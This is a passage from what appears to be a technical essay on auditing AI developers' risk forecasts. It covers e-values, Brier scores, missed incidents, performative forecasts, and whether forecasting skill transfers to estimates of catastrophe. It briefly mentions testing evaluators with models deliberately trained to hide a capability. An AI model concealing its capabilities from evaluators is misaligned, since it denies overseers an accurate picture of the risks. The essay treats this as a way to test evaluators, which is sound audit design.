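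Henzi and Ziegel point out that researchers often try a method on a small part of the data and continue if the results look promising. An auditor who counts a pilot only when it goes well is selecting questions by their outcomes, so the auditor should decide before a pilot whether its results will count.

### Who records the outcomes

A developer shouldn't decide how its own forecast questions turned out, because it has the most to gain from a false record when harm occurs. If the developer forecasts a 2% chance of an attack and the baseline forecasts 5%, leaving one attack off the list adds as much to the developer's lead in total Brier score as about 28 questions without an attack.

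Even honest record-keepers miss incidents. Suppose the baseline's 5% is exactly right and the developer says 2%. If more than 30% of incidents go unrecorded, the recorded rate falls below the break-even probability of 3.5%, and the developer gets the better expected score. Collecting more data with the same gaps would strengthen the false conclusion that the developer's forecast is more accurate.

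Even a small error can weaken the guarantee of a long audit. *Asymptotic e-processes* (Massiani, Schulze and Mollenhauer, 2026) shows that when e-values with expected values slightly above 1 are multiplied, the excess compounds. Suppose the baseline forecast is 30%, the developer's is 10%, the true probability is the break-even 20%, and the resolver misses one event in 20. The expected e-value per question is then 1.006 instead of 1. After 100 questions, the guaranteed limit on false rejections has risen from 5% to 9.3%, and after about 480 there is no guarantee left.

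The auditor can allow for unrecorded events by lowering the edge of the null hypothesis. If at most 5% of events go unrecorded, a true probability of at least 20% implies a recorded rate of at least 19%. Using 19% instead of 20% in the e-value formula restores the error guarantee. If the developer's forecast of 10% matches the recorded rate, the auditor then needs about 98 questions to reach an e-value of 20, up from 82. When the developer's forecast is higher than the baseline's, the auditor should allow for false reports of events instead.

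Comparing two lists of incidents gives a rough idea of how large this allowance should be. If a government agency lists 20 incidents, a group of journalists lists 15, and 10 appear on both, the standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The combined lists contain 25 incidents, so they miss about a sixth of the estimated total. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent, and it will be too low if companies conceal the same incidents from both groups.

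Two audits with the same e-value can therefore deserve different amounts of trust. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) make a similar point with two hospitals that use identical diagnostic systems with 94% accuracy. One hospital introduced the system through a randomised rollout, recorded when doctors overruled it, and kept records that outsiders could check, while the other has only the accuracy figure. They argue that only the first hospital can defend a confident decision to keep using the system.

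### Capabilities that nobody observes

Even an honest resolver with full access can record only what evaluators find. Suppose 40% of new models have a dangerous capability, but evaluators detect it in only a quarter of those. The recorded rate is then 10%. After about 41 questions, a developer that forecasts 10% would reach an e-value of 20 against a baseline that forecasts 40%, even though 40% is the true rate.

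The developer correctly predicted the evaluators' results, so this is not a statistical error. But it would be a mistake to report the verdict as one about capabilities. The auditor should word the question as "Will the evaluator find…", fix the evaluator's access and budget, and use the same wording when announcing the result.

The auditor can also test the evaluators by giving them models deliberately trained to hide a capability. If they find it in only one in four of these models, a low detection rate among new models isn't reassuring. But natural capabilities may be harder to find than planted ones, and Srivastava and Sah cite work suggesting that some safety properties may be impossible to determine from a system's observed behaviour alone.

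### Forecasts that change their outcomes

Scoring rules were designed for forecasters who only observe events. In 1956 McCarthy, one of the first to study these rules, explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. An AI developer can influence many of the events in an audit, sometimes just by publishing its forecast. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it predicts.

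Suppose a developer sees a 30% risk of an incident, publishes that forecast, then adds safeguards that cut the risk to 5%. The baseline forecast is 10%. The developer's expected Brier gap is (0.10 − 0.05)² − (0.30 − 0.05)² = −0.06, so it will probably lose to the baseline, even though its warning may have prevented the incident. If it had planned the safeguards before forecasting and published 5%, its expected gap would have been +0.0025.

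Sometimes no forecast can be right, because the forecast itself changes the risk. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards whenever the developer's forecast is above 10%, and the risk is 2% with safeguards and 20% without them. A forecast of 10% or less then makes the true risk 20%, and any higher forecast makes it 2%.

In milder cases an accurate forecast exists, but it may not earn the best score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. Suppose people take more care when the developer's forecast p is higher, so that the true probability is

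π = 0.30 − 0.5p.

A forecast of 20% is the fixed point, because it leads to a true probability of 20%. But a developer paid for its own Brier score does best with 27.5%, which brings the true probability down to about 16%. The forecast is less accurate, but the event has become more predictable, and the second effect outweighs the first. The best forecast changes if the developer is paid for its score gap:

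| What the developer is paid for | Its best forecast | Resulting true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its own Brier score | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| The gap, when the baseline says 25% | 21.3% | 19.4% |
| The gap, when the baseline says 20% | 20% | 20% |

Comparing the developer with a baseline reduces the distortion because making the event more predictable helps both. The developer still gains by moving the true probability away from the baseline's forecast. That gain disappears in the last row, where the baseline's forecast already accounts for the developer's influence.

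For the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best forecast is off by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the first row, this bound is 0.5 × 22.5, or 11.25 percentage points, which equals the actual error. For yes-or-no questions, they also construct scores that make the error arbitrarily small, but the penalty for a given mistake then varies enormously with the probability. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

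### When the developer decides the answer

The developer decides the outcome of some questions, such as those about its own risk ratings and release dates. Suppose the baseline can only give 50% on a series of these questions, while the developer gives 1% or 99% each time and then acts accordingly. If the auditor bets on the developer's numbers, the e-value passes 20 after 11 questions.

The error guarantee still holds here. In Choe and Ramdas's version of the game, Reality may choose the true probability after seeing both forecasts, even to help one side. The developer's forecasts were better, so rejecting the null hypothesis is correct. But Choe and Ramdas explicitly leave strategic behaviour aside, and here it changes what the developer's win means. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning (discovering a pattern in the world) from steering (pushing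 the world towards the prediction). The 11 questions show that the developer can steer, which was already known.

A calibration test wouldn't reveal whether a predictor had shaped the outcomes it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can do so and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the outcomes, and raises the question of whether such predictions are valuable.

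Before the forecasts are locked, the auditor should therefore mark every question that the developer could settle by its own decision, and leave those questions out of the main result. Rewording can make some of the other questions harder to game. A developer can make "Will a model score at least 60% by 30 June?" resolve as no by delaying a release until July. Delaying doesn't work if the question is about the next model it releases, although the developer could still withhold that model altogether.

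Financial rewards make the problem worse. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a company's internal prediction market on whether a product will be released may reward employees for sabotaging it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds that strictly proper scores don't deter such manipulation and constructs a simple class of scores that does. Staff who can affect an outcome shouldn't receive a bonus that depends on it.

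Rewarding only the verdict creates a different incentive. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that when only the best-scoring forecaster wins a prize, forecasters can often improve their chances by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. An e-value threshold with a deadline works like a prize. Suppose the baseline says 30%, the developer correctly believes 10%, and the auditor bets on whatever the developer states. If only 26 questions will resolve before a licensing decision, an honest developer has a 6.5% chance of reaching an e-value of 20. If it says 0.1% instead, its chance rises to 13.5%, because it needs only 19 questions without an event. Regulators should look at the total score and the confidence sequence as well as the threshold, since an event after a forecast of 0.1% would hurt the developer far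 more on those measures than an event after a forecast of 10%.

### Forecasts that depend on safeguards

The developer that warned of a 30% risk and then reduced it could have given two forecasts, one with the safeguards and one without. In the regulator's case, "2% with safeguards and 20% without" is correct whatever the regulator does. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional forecasts solve the problem if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition and nothing else influences both the condition and the outcome. The second requirement is hard to meet. If a developer adds safeguards mainly to its most dangerous models, for example, those models may still cause more incidents than the ones without safeguards.

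Scoring these forecasts is harder than making them, because the auditor sees the outcome under only one condition. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the decision-maker picks the first action and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action 20% and leaves the second at 25%, the decision-maker picks the second, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The decision-maker never tries the first action, so nobody finds out that the 20% was false.

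Using the score gap removes the reward for choosing the more predictable action, but the developer can still steer the decision towards the action on which the baseline is most wrong. If the baseline gives the two actions 50% and 40%, the developer gets an expected gap of zero by reporting honestly and 0.0225 by reporting the false 20%. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that competition between forecasters whose scores sum to zero can eliminate the incentive to influence the decision. The example shows that a poorly informed baseline doesn't provide that protection.

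Another solution is to choose the action partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If an auditor arranged for 5% of comparable deployments to go without safeguards, the scores for those deployments would be multiplied by 20. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that this method requires the decision-maker to sometimes take an action that is worse according to the forecasts. Here that could mean releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, which nobody should do to improve a scoring rule. The paper instead proposes forecasting a proxy that can be observed whichever action is taken. For example, an auditor could have testers attack the same model in a closed environment, once with the safeguards and once without, and score both forecasts. This measures how well the safeguards resist testers, who may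 be less persistent than real attackers.

### From capability questions to catastrophes

Suppose the audit avoids all these problems and the developer clearly beats the baseline on several hundred capability questions. The developer also puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01% a year, while the baseline puts it at 1%. The e-value supports the 0.01% only if skill at forecasting capabilities carries over to forecasting catastrophes, and no outcome in the record tests whether it does.

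There is reason to expect accuracy on checkable questions to transfer partly to catastrophic risks, because many routes to catastrophe pass through capabilities that evaluators can measure. A forecaster who keeps misjudging what models can do will probably misjudge those routes too. Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on questions with known answers as a necessary condition for trusting estimates of risks that nobody can observe. Passing such a test is also some evidence of skill, because a bad forecaster might have failed it. Lorenz and Fritz's panels of language models passed on cybersecurity tests and agreed with human experts on most of the quantities in three risk studies. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the experts' estimates can't be checked either.

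Lorenz and Fritz's results also give reasons for doubt. When they hid the names of the AI agents and of the test, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was −0.22 on one cybersecurity test and −0.40 on another. With full information it rose to 0.97 and 0.92, and most of the improvement came from learning which agents were involved. The panels were good at placing a known agent among others with known results, but a first catastrophe has no comparable cases with known results. A catastrophe forecast also usually needs long-range extrapolations and open-ended counts, on which the panels disagreed most with human experts and every panel was least certain.

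Human forecasters provide little evidence either way. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on the resolved questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's existential-risk tournament. When two such groups disagree about the long term, their short-term records therefore give no reason to prefer one group's estimate.

The most serious objection may be about incentives. A developer has reason to forecast test scores accurately, because the auditor will soon compare its numbers with the results. It has no such reason when it forecasts a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, because that forecast will almost certainly never harm it noticeably and may help it avoid regulation. A good record on capability questions shows that the developer can forecast well when someone is checking, but its unchecked forecasts could still be careless or dishonest.

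The doubt about transfer has a large effect on the final number. Suppose a regulator would accept the developer's 0.01% if its skill transfers and would otherwise fall back on the baseline's 1%. The regulator's own probability is then a weighted average of the two:

| Regulator's confidence that skill transfers | Resulting annual probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.505% |
| 90% | 0.109% |
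| 99% | 0.020% |

If the regulator is 90% confident that the skill transfers, the result is still 11 times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the skill doesn't transfer. Raising the e-value on capability questions from 20 to 20 million would hardly change this, because it would only make the regulator surer of the developer's skill on those questions, which is already established.

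To look for evidence on transfer, the auditor can group the questions in advance by how close they are to the harm, from test scores to attacks on models in closed environments, small real incidents, and larger ones. If the developer's lead shrinks from each group to the next, the regulator should put little weight on the 0.01%. If the lead holds, some confidence is reasonable, but the groups nearest to catastrophe will have the fewest events, and the step from the larger incidents to catastrophe will still be an extrapolation.
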